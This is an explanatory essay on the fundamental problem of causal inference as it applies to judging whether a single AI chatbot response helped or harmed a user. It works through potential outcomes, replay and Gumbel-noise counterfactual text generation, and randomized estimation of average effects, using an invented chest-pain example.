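# The fundamental problem of causal inference in judging single AI responses

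## Potential outcomes and the response that was not given

The fundamental problem of causal inference is that nobody can observe, for one person at one moment, both what followed an action and what would have followed a different one. This makes it hard to know whether a single response from an AI system helped or harmed the person who received it. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has discomfort in her chest. The system can give response *a*, that this is probably heartburn, or response *b*, that she should call an ambulance. Among users who write with this complaint, a serious complication follows in 30% of cases under *a* and in 10% under *b*. The user and the numbers are fictional and don't reflect how real chatbots perform or how dangerous real chest pain is. If the system gives *a* and the user has a serious complication three days later, whether *a* caused the complication depends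 on what would have happened to her under *b*, which nobody observed.

### The user, the two responses and the outcome

Statisticians often analyse such cases with potential outcomes, a notation that gives each possible action its own outcome for a given unit. A unit is the thing a treatment acts on, here one user in one conversation at one moment. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, a draft chapter for their textbook, count the same person at a different time as a different unit, because aspirin may affect a morning headache differently from an evening one. A user who asks about her chest again on Thursday is therefore a second unit.

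Here, "treatment" means the response given, as opposed to a stated alternative response, and does not refer to medical care. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, also requires that each unit could have received either treatment. The response meets this requirement because the system could have produced *b* instead. The user's age does not meet it because her age could not have been changed that night. Her age, her medical history and the words she typed come before the treatment, and the complication comes after it.

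An outcome needs a definition and a date of measurement. Let Y equal 1 if the user has a serious complication within seven days of her message, and 0 if she does not. A different window could change the effect. If calling an ambulance only postpones a complication from day three to day nine, *b* changes Y from 1 to 0 with a seven-day window but leaves it at 1 with a thirty-day window.

The user's two potential outcomes are Y(a), the value Y would take if she received *a*, and Y(b), the value it would take if she received *b*. The individual effect is Y(a) − Y(b). It equals 1 if she would have a complication under *a* and none under *b*, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 if both responses would lead to the same result. Both values concern the same user on the same night. Someone who says "She was fine until she asked the chatbot" is comparing her condition before and after the response, without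 considering what would have happened under *b*.

Once the system gives *a*, Y(b) becomes the counterfactual outcome, which is never observed. Nobody can see both values on the same unit, so Holland wrote that it is "impossible to observe the effect of t on u", where t is the treatment and u the unit. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and, by the test at the end, can no longer spend that year on the standard one. Holland emphasised the word "observe", and relevant knowledge about the missing value may well exist. Doctors know something about chest pain, and researchers who assign responses at random to many users can estimate an average effect. But applying such knowledge to an individual user requires assumptions, which Holland warned that people usually cannot test.

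Potential-outcomes notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 Polish paper on farm trials, translated into English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman assigned each plot of a field an "unknown potential yield" for every crop variety, although only one variety would ever grow there. He pictured an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes that plot's balls disappear from all the others. According to Imbens and Rubin, statisticians used the notation only for randomized experiments for the next half century. Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, then extended it to studies without randomization. Rubin wrote in 1978 of "the fundamental problem facing inference for causal effects", and Holland gave the problem its present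 name in 1986.

### Four types of user

Each user has two potential outcomes, each either 0 or 1, so there are four possible kinds of user. Imbens and Rubin list the same four possibilities for aspirin and headaches.

| Type of user | Y(a) | Y(b) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed by *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Helped by *a* | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Complication either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No complication either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

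The second type may seem odd because *b* is the cautious response. One example is a user who actually has heartburn and would catch a serious infection on the hospital ward if an ambulance took her there.

Suppose again that the system gives *a* and a complication follows. Then Y(a) = 1, which rules out "helped by *a*" and "no complication either way". The user may be of the type "harmed by *a*", in which case the response caused the complication, or of the type "complication either way", in which case she would also have had one under *b*. If she had come through the week well, Y(a) would be 0, and she would be of the type "helped by *a*" or "no complication either way". Whichever response the system gives and whatever follows, the observed outcome rules out two types and leaves two, one of which always has an effect of zero.

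As far as this outcome goes, *a* cannot have harmed a user who received it and had no complication, and it cannot have helped a user who received it and had one. The observation does not establish whether *a* made any difference to either user. A fuller record of the week would not establish this by itself, because it would still cover only what happened under *a*. A cardiologist might read the scans and conclude that an ambulance would have come too late anyway, but that would be an inference about Y(b), based on what medicine has learned from other patients.

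### Compared with what

The effect of *a* in the table is its effect relative to *b*. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even when ordinary speech leaves the other cause out. Imbens and Rubin give the example of a woman who "got a good job because she went to college". Without college she might have joined the army or an artists' colony, and the job she would have had is not well defined until someone specifies the alternative.

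A chatbot's response has many possible alternatives, such as no reply, a question about other symptoms, or the phone number of a nurse line. Suppose that without a reply the user would have gone back to bed, just as she did after *a*, and had the same complication. Then, for her, *a* had no effect relative to silence and a harmful effect relative to *b*. For one user and a yes-or-no outcome, changing the alternative can change whether there is an effect but cannot reverse its sign, because Y(a) is fixed, though the sign of an average effect across users can reverse.

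*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a mid-2026 essay by Tappin, shows that a chatbot's measured effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. In one experiment it describes, researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount in the two groups that talked, and the other two groups reported no such fall. The chatbot therefore reduced loneliness relative to YouTube but had little or no effect relative to a stranger. Tappin criticizes the study because the researchers dropped some participants based on answers given after the treatment, which can bias the estimates. He also notes that nobody in the study spent the time with friends or family. A chatbot might look worse against that alternative.

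Saying that "the system should have been more careful" therefore does not specify a treatment. Someone has to state the response the system should have given. From here on, *b* denotes that response.

### When Y(a) has a definite value

The notation assumes that "the outcome under *a*" is one definite thing. Part of this assumption is consistency, which means that if the user received *a*, her observed outcome is Y(a). Consistency can fail if, for example, the log contains the full text of *a* but her phone displayed only the first line, because she then received a different treatment from the one in the log.

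Imbens and Rubin combine two further conditions in what they call the stable unit treatment value assumption. One is no interference, meaning that other people's treatments do not change this person's outcome. They imagine two people with headaches in one room, where the first will have no peace unless the second takes an aspirin and stops complaining. Each person then has four potential outcomes instead of two, one for each combination of treatments. With n people there are 2ⁿ combinations, or over a million for twenty people.

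Interference could occur between chatbot users. If a popular system gives *b* to thousands of people in one city on the same night, ambulances arrive late, and Y(b) for any one of them depends on how many others also received *b*. The rate of 10% might hold only while *b* is rare. Tappin describes a less obvious form of interference, in which nearly everyone uses chatbots and the friend you would have called may be "busy with their bot". Analysts can sometimes restore the assumption of no interference by treating a whole community, rather than a person, as the unit, but that doesn't help with a question about one user.

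The remaining condition is that a treatment has no hidden versions with different results. In Imbens and Rubin's example, an old, weak tablet and a fresh one are both labeled "aspirin". This condition is hard to meet when the treatment is text. "Probably heartburn, so take an antacid and get some sleep" fits the description of *a*, but so does "This is probably heartburn, but call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm." A user whose pain spreads might have a complication after the first text and none after the second, so "Y(a)" would not have a single value for her. Versions may differ if they lead to the same outcome, so replacing "call" with "phone" is harmless. But someone has to judge which differences matter, without being able to try both versions on the same user.

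Imbens and Rubin offer several ways to handle multiple versions of a treatment. An analyst can count each version as a separate treatment, define the treatment as a random draw from the versions, or measure the outcome so coarsely (dead or alive, for instance) that the versions no longer differ. The first option works well for *a* because the log contains the exact words. But nobody wrote *b*, so a reviewer must either compose it or use a random draw from the system's possible ambulance responses. With a random draw, a 10% complication rate over many users still makes sense, but one user's missing outcome may depend on which wording is drawn. It is cleaner to let *a* and *b* stand for two fixed texts.

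Comparing two fixed texts also avoids a problem in estimating the effect of a single property of language. If someone compares *a* with *b* to estimate the effect of urgency, because *b* is more urgent, the result may also reflect differences in length, vocabulary and the action each text recommends. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes changing one perceived quality of a text from assigning the text a new label, which may alter its other attributes as well. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, found that a poor approximation of the remaining wording can bias the estimated effect of the part under study. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, also report significant bias in naive estimates. However, even a perfect estimate of the difference between two whole responses would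 leave open which words in *a* did the harm.

Longer conversations are even harder to judge. The chest discomfort might come up at turn 20 of a 40-turn conversation about stress at work, where the response is one treatment in a sequence of forty. With just two candidate responses at each turn, there are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, more than a trillion, and that excludes variation in the user's replies, which will also differ. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, stress that user and system produce a conversation jointly. They imagine a chatbot instructed to be uncivil, talking to a therapist and to an internet troll. The therapist soon steers it towards civility and the troll answers with an insult, so the same assignment leads to two quite different conversations.

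Fresh and Shin therefore keep apart several effects that people tend to run together:

- A message effect compares two messages at one point and holds the history before that point fixed.
- A policy effect compares two rules for producing messages, such as two versions of a chatbot.
- A conversation effect compares one complete exchange with another.

A user who asks whether "the chatbot" harmed her could mean any of these effects, and the answers may differ. The message effect is the appropriate one for judging a single response. The first 19 turns are then part of the unit's history, like the user's age, and everything after the response counts as a consequence of it, including her replies and whatever the system writes next.

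This is also why replaying a conversation with one message changed does not recover the missing outcome. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), researchers neutralized one earlier assistant message at a time, kept the recorded user messages, and had the same model regenerate its later messages. They obtained 1,440 valid branches from 237 conversations. This method suits their purpose of measuring how an earlier message influences what the model does later, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to the chest case. If the user's next recorded message asks which antacid to buy, the replay would have her ask that right after reading that she should call an ambulance.

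### Forward and backward questions

People ask two different causal questions about a response. The forward question is what outcome to expect if the system gives *a* and what outcome to expect if it gives *b*. The backward question is whether the response this user received caused her outcome. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) illustrates both with Ann, who has a headache. Before taking aspirin, she wonders whether it would clear the headache within half an hour. After she has taken it and the headache has gone, she wonders whether the aspirin was the cause.

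*The Probability of Causation* (2017) adds numbers to Ann's case: 30% of comparable people recover with aspirin and 12% without. Before she decides, Ann can regard herself as just like those people, so other things being equal she should take the aspirin. Afterwards, it is no longer obvious how to use the percentages, because she already knows that she took the aspirin and recovered. She is uncertain about whether the aspirin caused her recovery.

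Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, divide questions about individuals more finely, into four categories that also apply to the chest case. Forecasting means estimating how likely a complication is for a user who has received *a*, which is 30%. Decision means choosing which response to give by comparing 30% with 10%. Backcasting means starting from a user with a complication and inferring which response she received. If the system gives *a* to 1,000 users and *b* to another 1,000, then 300 complications follow *a* and 100 follow *b*, so the probability that she received *a* is 300/400, or 75%. Attribution means determining whether *a* caused her complication.

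That 75% does not answer the attribution question. Dawid and Musio warn against treating it as if it did, since a person may well have taken a drug that had nothing to do with her illness. In the chest case, we already know from the log that the user received *a*, so backcasting adds nothing, and we still don't know whether *a* caused her complication. Either *a* harmed her or she would have had a complication whichever response she received, and the groups behind the 30% and 10% rates may include both types of user.

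Holland thought that statistics had more to offer on the effects of causes than on the causes of effects, and he made the effects of causes his subject. Dawid and Musio go further, arguing that two ordinary forecasts are enough to answer a question about the effects of a cause, with no need for counterfactual outcomes. They argue that a question about the causes of an effect does require counterfactual outcomes, and that any answer to it is partly arbitrary. More information about the case can reduce this arbitrariness but cannot, in general, remove it.

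## Why generating another response does not reveal the missing outcome

Most chatbots have a button that regenerates a response, so a user who received *a* could press it, get *b*, and compare the two texts. But Y concerns the week after her message, and she has only one such week. Suppose she has been hospitalized when she presses the button three days later, and the system produces *b* word for word. She learns that the system could have produced *b*, which matters if someone doubts that *b* was a realistic alternative. But she did not have *b* on the night it might have changed something, so Y(b) is still missing.

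Generating *b* on the same night doesn't reveal the missing outcome either. She would read *a* and then *b* a minute later, which is a separate treatment with its own potential outcome. Having read two contradictory answers, she might dismiss *b* as a glitch, or trust neither and ring her sister.

### Holland's scientific solution

People often learn about an alternative by trying it afterwards, and Holland described what they must assume to do so. He gave two ways around the fundamental problem. The statistical solution replaces the individual effect with an average over many units. The scientific solution keeps the individual effect but assumes that an outcome observed at another time, or on another unit, equals the missing one. In his example, a scientist has studied some laboratory equipment so carefully that she believes an earlier reading without the treatment would still hold today.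 She then needs only one new reading, taken with the treatment.

Trying both treatments on the same unit requires two assumptions:

- Temporal stability means that the outcome of a treatment does not depend on when someone applies it.
- Causal transience means that the earlier treatment, and the act of measuring its result, do not change the unit enough to affect the later outcome.

A light switch usually satisfies both temporal stability and causal transience. You see a dark room with the switch off, then a lit room after you flick it on, and you conclude that the switch made the difference. Holland pointed out that this conclusion depends on the circumstances. If the light had been going on and off for no apparent reason, you would have reason to doubt temporal stability, and therefore the conclusion. Causal transience could also fail, for instance if an old bulb burns out the first time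 you switch it on.

Neither condition holds for Holland's fourth grader. If she takes the standard arithmetic programme the year after the new one, she is a year older and has already learned much of the arithmetic. Her second test score is therefore the outcome of the standard programme for a different kind of pupil.

A third assumption, unit homogeneity, allows a comparison between two units instead of two times. It holds that the two units would have the same outcome as each other under *a*, and likewise under *b*. Laboratory scientists make this plausible by preparing samples until they look identical in every relevant respect, although, as Holland noted, this cannot prove the assumption.

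The numbers in the chest case rule out unit homogeneity across all users with this complaint. If every user had the same Y(a), the complication rate under *a* would be either 0% or 100%, and it is 30%. A stranger who typed the same message and received *b* therefore cannot simply stand in for our user. (This reasoning treats each user's outcome under *a* as settled, leaving aside any chance in the outcome itself.)

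### Restoring a coding agent's container

Experiments on software can come much closer to the light switch example. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands. It often works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. An operator can save a snapshot of the container, let the agent take one action, record the result, then restore the snapshot and let the agent take a different action. Suppose a program fails one of its tests, and the agent can either upgrade an outdated library or rewrite the function that uses it. The outcome is whether every test passes ten minutes later. The operator tries the upgrade first, and the tests fail. The operator then restores the snapshot and tries the rewrite, and the tests pass.

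Restoring the snapshot largely achieves causal transience because it undoes the upgrade's changes to the files. But a snapshot of the files alone omits running programs and the contents of memory, so the operator must also save those or restart the programs in the same way.

Services outside the container are harder to control. The upgrade may download the library from a public server, and if the library's maintainers publish a corrected version between the two runs, temporal stability fails. The first run can also affect the second through an outside service. The service might count the first run's requests towards a daily limit, or a shared database might still contain a record the agent wrote. Restoring the container does not reverse these changes or recall any emails the agent sent.

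Random numbers also differ between runs. The tests may run in random order, the program may generate random inputs, and the agent's later steps depend on random choices. The operator can fix the seeds, the starting values from which a computer derives its random numbers, and replace outside services with recordings of their replies. Or the operator can leave the randomness in and run each action fifty times. That gives a success rate for each of the two actions from the same starting point, rather than one definite outcome for each.

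A simple check is to run the same action twice from the same snapshot. If the results differ, the snapshot left out something that affects the result. If they agree, the assumptions become more credible, though a third run could still differ. Using recorded services and fixed seeds leaves little room for doubt.

All of this works only for outcomes that the operator can restore, such as whether the tests pass. The operator cannot use it to find out whether a colleague who reads the rewritten function will introduce a bug next month, because the colleague is outside the container.

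### Repeated trials on one person

In a conversation, only the software can start again. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe current language models as stateless, meaning that they keep no internal memory. If an operator resubmits the original conversation without anything that came later, the model starts from the same text. But the user still remembers *a*. She may have taken an antacid because of it, and her heart's condition may have changed in the past hour. A simulated user could start again from the same point, but the trial would then be on the simulation.

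Medicine does have a way of trying two treatments on one patient. In a single-person crossover trial, also called an n-of-1 trial, the patient alternates between the treatments over several periods, preferably in random order and without knowing which one she is getting. Between periods there is usually a washout, a gap that lets the last treatment wear off. (Doctors rely on a looser version of the same reasoning when they stop a suspect drug and later restart it.)

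These trials suit long-term conditions that stay fairly stable, such as chronic pain or poor sleep, and treatments that work and wear off quickly. The outcome must also be able to recur. A heart attack is a bad candidate because the patient may not survive the first period, and if she does, her condition will have changed.

Some uses of chatbots would fit. For example, a user might ask every night for something to help him fall asleep, and the system might randomly send either a short story or a description of a long train journey. If, over twenty nights, he takes an average of 25 minutes to fall asleep after a story and 35 after a train journey, the estimated effect of the story for him is 10 minutes less time awake.

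That is more personal than an average over thousands of users, but it is still an average. Each night counts as a separate unit, just as a morning headache and an evening headache do. The trial doesn't show how long he would have lain awake last Tuesday with the train journey. To say "10 minutes longer" about that night, someone has to assume the effect was the same as on his other nights.

The larger difficulty with chatbots is carry-over, an effect of one treatment that lasts into the next period. Replace the story with instructions for a breathing exercise, and suppose that the user learns it the first time and falls asleep in 25 minutes every night from then on. Without it he would need 35 minutes, so the true effect of teaching him the exercise is 10 minutes. Consider a trial of just two nights:

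| Order | First night | Second night | Apparent benefit of the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, then train journey | 25 min | 25 min | 0 min |
| Train journey, then exercise | 35 min | 25 min | 10 min |

Averaged over the two orders, the apparent benefit is 5 minutes, half the true effect. Adding more nights increases the error, because nearly all the train-journey nights then come after he has learned the exercise. With enough nights, the exercise would appear to have almost no effect, because reading it once is enough for it to help him on the train-journey nights too.

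A longer washout may solve the problem for a drug, because the body clears it, but a washout for advice would have to last until the user forgot the advice, and people are meant to remember useful advice. The same problem arises with persuasion. If a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory on Monday, he will not have his original beliefs on Friday, and he will hear the opposite argument as a rebuttal. Giving the two messages to different people avoids carry-over, but then the comparison depends on unit homogeneity or yields only an average effect.

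### What the model would have written

A user might also ask about the system's own behaviour, such as "Would it have mentioned my heart if I'd said that the discomfort started on the stairs?" or whether last month's version of the model would have given the same answer. In these questions, the unit is one run of the model, the treatment is the prompt or the version, and the outcome is a text. Even a complete answer would leave Y(b) unknown, because it wouldn't show what the user would have done with the text. But it would help establish whether *a* depended on what she left out.

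Rerunning a language model with a changed prompt does not necessarily show what it would have written had the original prompt been different, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called a sampler draws one. Developers can switch the randomness off, at least approximately, and then everyone agrees that a rerun with the changed prompt gives the counterfactual text. With the randomness on, the new text may differ from the original because of the changed prompt or because of a new draw.

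Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that, asked for its favourite colour, answers blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. They consider what it would have said next if it had answered purple. The model thanks the user for asking in an ordinary rerun from "purple", but when the rerun uses the original randomness, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender, which has the same structure as the first answer.

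To hold the randomness fixed, they use a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and unobserved noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently developed nearly the same approach. Both rely on the Gumbel-max trick. For each token *t*, the sampler takes the logarithm of its probability p(t), adds a random number U(t), and picks the token with the highest total:

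chosen token = the *t* with the largest value of log p(t) + U(t)

The random numbers U(t) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This makes the sampler pick each token with exactly the probability p(t). The counterfactual token is the one with the highest log p(t) + U(t) when p(t) comes from the changed prompt and each U(t) stays the same.

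Suppose the model has written "This sounds like" and has three possible next tokens: "angina" (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart), "heartburn" and "strain". Their probabilities are 10%, 50% and 40% for the user's original message. If she had added that the discomfort started on the stairs, the probabilities would have been 60%, 30% and 10%. The table shows one possible set of noise values.

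| Token | Noise | Original probability | Original total | Changed probability | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| angina | 0.20 | 10% | −2.10 | 60% | −0.31 |
| heartburn | 1.10 | 50% | 0.41 | 30% | −0.10 |
| strain | 0.40 | 40% | −0.52 | 10% | −1.90 |

"Heartburn" has the highest total in both cases, so on this run the model would have written "heartburn" even if she had mentioned the stairs. If the noise for "angina" were 0.90 instead of 0.20, its total for the original message would rise to −1.40, and the model would still write "heartburn". But its total for the changed message would be 0.39, so the model would have written "angina" if she had mentioned the stairs. The same observed token is therefore compatible with different counterfactual tokens, depending on noise that the user never sees.

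Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token so that they can later regenerate the same noise and calculate the counterfactual text. They note that reusing the original seed is not enough when the rerun begins partway through a response, because the generator would start its sequence from the beginning and give each remaining token noise that belonged to a different position.

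Without such a record, Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text. If the model wrote "heartburn", the total for "heartburn" must have exceeded the other two. Their procedure draws a plausible value for the winning total, draws the other totals given that they are lower, and subtracts the logarithms of the original probabilities (or equivalent scores) to recover the noise. It then reuses this noise with the changed prompt or model. Repeating the procedure gives a range of possible counterfactual texts. In the three-token example, the answer is "heartburn" in about 53% of cases and "angina" in about 47%.

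A model repeats this step for every token in a full response, and each new token affects the probabilities of those after it. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve. The new story diverged from the original after a few words with fresh noise, and after several sentences with the original noise. Lyra ends up alone after losing her crew and family, while Maeve gets her lost love back. In a larger test with 2,000 prompts and two open models, they replaced one token in a response and regenerated the rest. The new text stayed closer to the old one when they reused the original noise than when they used fresh noise.

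The method can also show effects on individuals that don't appear in group figures. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model invent census records in which men and women had the same median income. They then switched each person's sex and kept the noise the same. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women.

Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to estimate how editing a model would have changed sentences it had already generated. They edited GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, to place the Louvre in Rome. In one original sentence, a Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308. In the counterfactual, a Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108, so the edit changed the date and founder as well as the location. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses inferred noise from student writing to adjust how closely a generated text resembles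 the original.

### Samplers that agree on probabilities and disagree on counterfactuals

The 53% depends on the choice of sampler. A more familiar method, sampling by cumulative probabilities, lists the tokens in a fixed order and gives each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. This method produces every token exactly as often as the Gumbel-max sampler does.

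If the tokens are ordered angina, heartburn, strain, "heartburn" covers 0.1 to 0.6 with the original message. If the user had mentioned the stairs, "angina" would cover 0 to 0.6, so any number that produced "heartburn" would certainly have produced "angina" as the counterfactual token. If the tokens are ordered heartburn, strain, angina, "heartburn" covers 0 to 0.5 with the original message. With the stairs mentioned, "heartburn" would cover 0 to 0.3, "strain" 0.3 to 0.4, and "angina" the rest. The counterfactual token is then "heartburn" in 60% of cases, and "strain" and "angina" in 20% each.

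More ordinary runs can't show which of these answers is right, because the samplers behave identically to each other on each prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. Choosing between them requires some further reason.

Both groups justify Gumbel noise partly by a property called counterfactual stability. The counterfactual token may differ from the observed one only if the change in the prompt raised the new token's probability relative to the observed token's. Mentioning the stairs cuts "heartburn" from 50% to 30% and "strain" from 40% to 10%. "Strain" lost proportionally more, so it would be odd to conclude that the extra detail would have turned "heartburn" into "strain". The Gumbel-max sampler never makes that switch, but the cumulative sampler with the order heartburn,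 strain, angina makes it in one out of five cases where "heartburn" was observed.

Ravfogel and colleagues also appeal to a precedent from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled human choices as a comparison of scores with random noise added. Gumbel noise is the kind that makes such a model match a language model's probabilities. This explains why someone adding noise to scores would choose Gumbel noise, but it is not evidence that a particular chatbot samples this way. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that stability may not suit every application, and that common settings that restrict the sampler to the most likely tokens can break the guarantee.

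### Beckers' case for running the changed prompt

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that all this machinery is unnecessary, because we can find out what the model might have written under another prompt by running it on that prompt. One run gives one possible counterfactual text, and many runs show how likely each text is. In the example, the answer is 60% "angina", 30% "heartburn" and 10% "strain", whatever the model wrote the first time.

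The argument depends on treating the sampler's draw as real chance. In Beckers' model, an observed token provides information only about what follows the exact text that preceded it. Changing the prompt changes the text before every token, so the original response provides no information about the response to the new prompt. The result is a distribution over texts that anyone with access to the model can estimate, even for commercial systems whose samplers are secret.

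Computers generate random numbers from a seed, so one could object that they don't produce real chance. Beckers answers with a model that uses the time of execution as its seed. If someone ran it on Tuesday, "What would it have written if the prompt had been different?" and "What would it have written if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday?" could have entirely different answers. Hardly anyone who asks about a model's behaviour wants the answer to depend on the day of the week. Beckers adds that the Gumbel approach doesn't describe the actual seed either, because it replaces the system's sampler with one chosen for its convenient properties.

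Beckers also shows how to obtain counterfactual stability without Gumbel noise, by running the changed prompt and excluding the tokens that stability rules out. In the example, this removes "strain" and leaves "heartburn" and "angina" in their ratio of 30 to 60.

| Method | heartburn | angina | strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the changed prompt | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Run the changed prompt, exclude unstable tokens | 33% | 67% | 0% |
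| Gumbel-max with inferred noise | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Cumulative, order angina, heartburn, strain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative, order heartburn, strain, angina | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Stability alone therefore cannot justify the Gumbel figure of 53%. Beckers gives a case where the observed token becomes impossible under the new prompt, leaving two other tokens with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Neither token would violate stability, yet the Gumbel method changes their probabilities to 35% and 65%. Beckers finds no basis for this change in the observation.

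On the Gumbel view, the word "heartburn" in the original response is evidence about what the model would have written after a different message, because it shows that the noise on this run favoured "heartburn", and the same noise would have been present with either message. Beckers disagrees, on the grounds that there is no such noise to carry over.

If a system uses a Gumbel sampler and keeps its random states, the replay correctly describes what that program would have produced, but few users are in a position to ask about such a system. If the sampler is unknown, there is no reason to prefer 53% to the other figures in the table. The 60% from fresh runs has a clear meaning that others can check, and it is closer to what our user presumably wants to know, which is how likely a fuller message was to get a warning about her heart. Shared noise is more useful to a developer who wants to compare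 two models without differences in luck, and Beckers notes that later work used it to make such comparisons with fewer samples.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises a separate objection to holding token noise fixed. In its example, a model playing a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the model had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. The token method makes "2" more likely in the lion case because the model picked "2" before, even though that choice was cautious. The same could happen with a chatbot that answers "Yes" to "Can I go to bed?", because giving the same advice in reply to "Should I call an ambulance?" would require a "No". The paper proposes inferring the meaning of the original choice, such as "cautious", and applying that to the new situation.

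However someone changes a prompt, the new version usually differs from the original in more ways than intended. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model they tested, DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a difference too small to distinguish from noise, so the first result is not good evidence of gender bias. When they reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical models, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with paraphrasing. The same method did detect a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

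A reviewer who wants to know whether mentioning the stairs would have changed the response should also run a version of the original message that is reworded without adding any information. Suppose "angina" appears in 10 of 100 runs of the original message and in 60 of 100 runs of the message that mentions the stairs. If it also appears in 55 of 100 runs of the reworded message, which never mentions them, most of the change may have come from the wording.

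## How average effects are estimated while individual effects stay unknown

Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many users. This works because the average effect is the difference between two averages, each of which needs only one outcome per user.

### Splitting the average effect

Write E[Y(a) − Y(b)] for the average effect, where E stands for the mean over a population of users. The direct way to calculate it is to subtract Y(b) from Y(a) for every user and average the results, but this requires both outcomes for everyone. Averaging first and subtracting afterwards gives the same number:

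E[Y(a) − Y(b)] = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(b)]

The average effect, E[Y(a) − Y(b)], equals E[Y(a)] − E[Y(b)]. Neither of these two averages requires both outcomes from the same user, so researchers can estimate E[Y(a)] from some users and E[Y(b)] from others.

The next table gives both potential outcomes for ten invented users, which nobody could see in reality. As before, 1 means a serious complication.

| User | Y(a) | Y(b) | Individual effect |
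|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The individual effects sum to 2, so their mean is 0.2, which equals 0.3 − 0.1. On average, *a* raises the complication rate by 20 percentage points relative to *b*. No individual user has an effect of 0.2. Response *a* harms users 1, 4 and 8, helps user 6 and makes no difference to the other six.

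Now suppose that researchers pick five of the ten at random to receive *a* and give *b* to the rest. They see this:

| User | Response | Y(a) | Y(b) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 1 | ? | ? |
| 2 | *b* | ? | 0 | ? |
| 3 | *b* | ? | 0 | ? |
| 4 | *a* | 1 | ? | ? |
| 5 | *b* | ? | 0 | ? |
| 6 | *a* | 0 | ? | ? |
| 7 | *a* | 0 | ? | ? |
| 8 | *b* | ? | 0 | ? |
| 9 | *a* | 0 | ? | ? |
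| 10 | *b* | ? | 0 | ? |
| Mean of the observed values | | 0.4 | 0.0 | |

Their estimate is 0.4, twice the true average effect. By bad luck, user 6, the only one who would have had a complication under *b*, received *a*. There are 252 ways to pick five users out of ten. The estimate is exactly 0.2 for 120 of them, 0 for 60 and 0.4 for another 60. It is 0.6 for six and −0.2 for the other six, which would make *a* look protective. The mean over all 252 is 0.2, so the method does not tend to err in either direction, although one small trial can be far off.

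Larger trials usually give estimates closer to the true average effect. If 1,000 users receive each response and the observed rates are 30% and 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16.6 to 23.4 points. Over many repeated trials, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The effect on each of the 2,000 users would still be unknown.

The researchers also cannot count how many users *a* harmed. Suppose the complication under *b* had happened to user 1 instead of user 6. The means would still be 0.3 and 0.1, but *a* would now harm two users instead of three, and help nobody. A trial of any size would give the same rates for both populations, so from the rates alone researchers can only narrow the share harmed to a range.

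### Why the assignment has to be random

Researchers see Y(a) only among users who received *a*, and the average in that group may differ from the average over everyone. Random assignment removes any systematic difference, because a coin toss takes no account of a user's potential outcomes, or of anything else about her. It follows that

E[Y(a) | received *a*] = E[Y(a)] and E[Y(b) | received *b*] = E[Y(b)]

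where the vertical bar means "among users who". The difference between the two observed rates then estimates the average effect, even if some of the characteristics that affect complications are ones nobody has measured.

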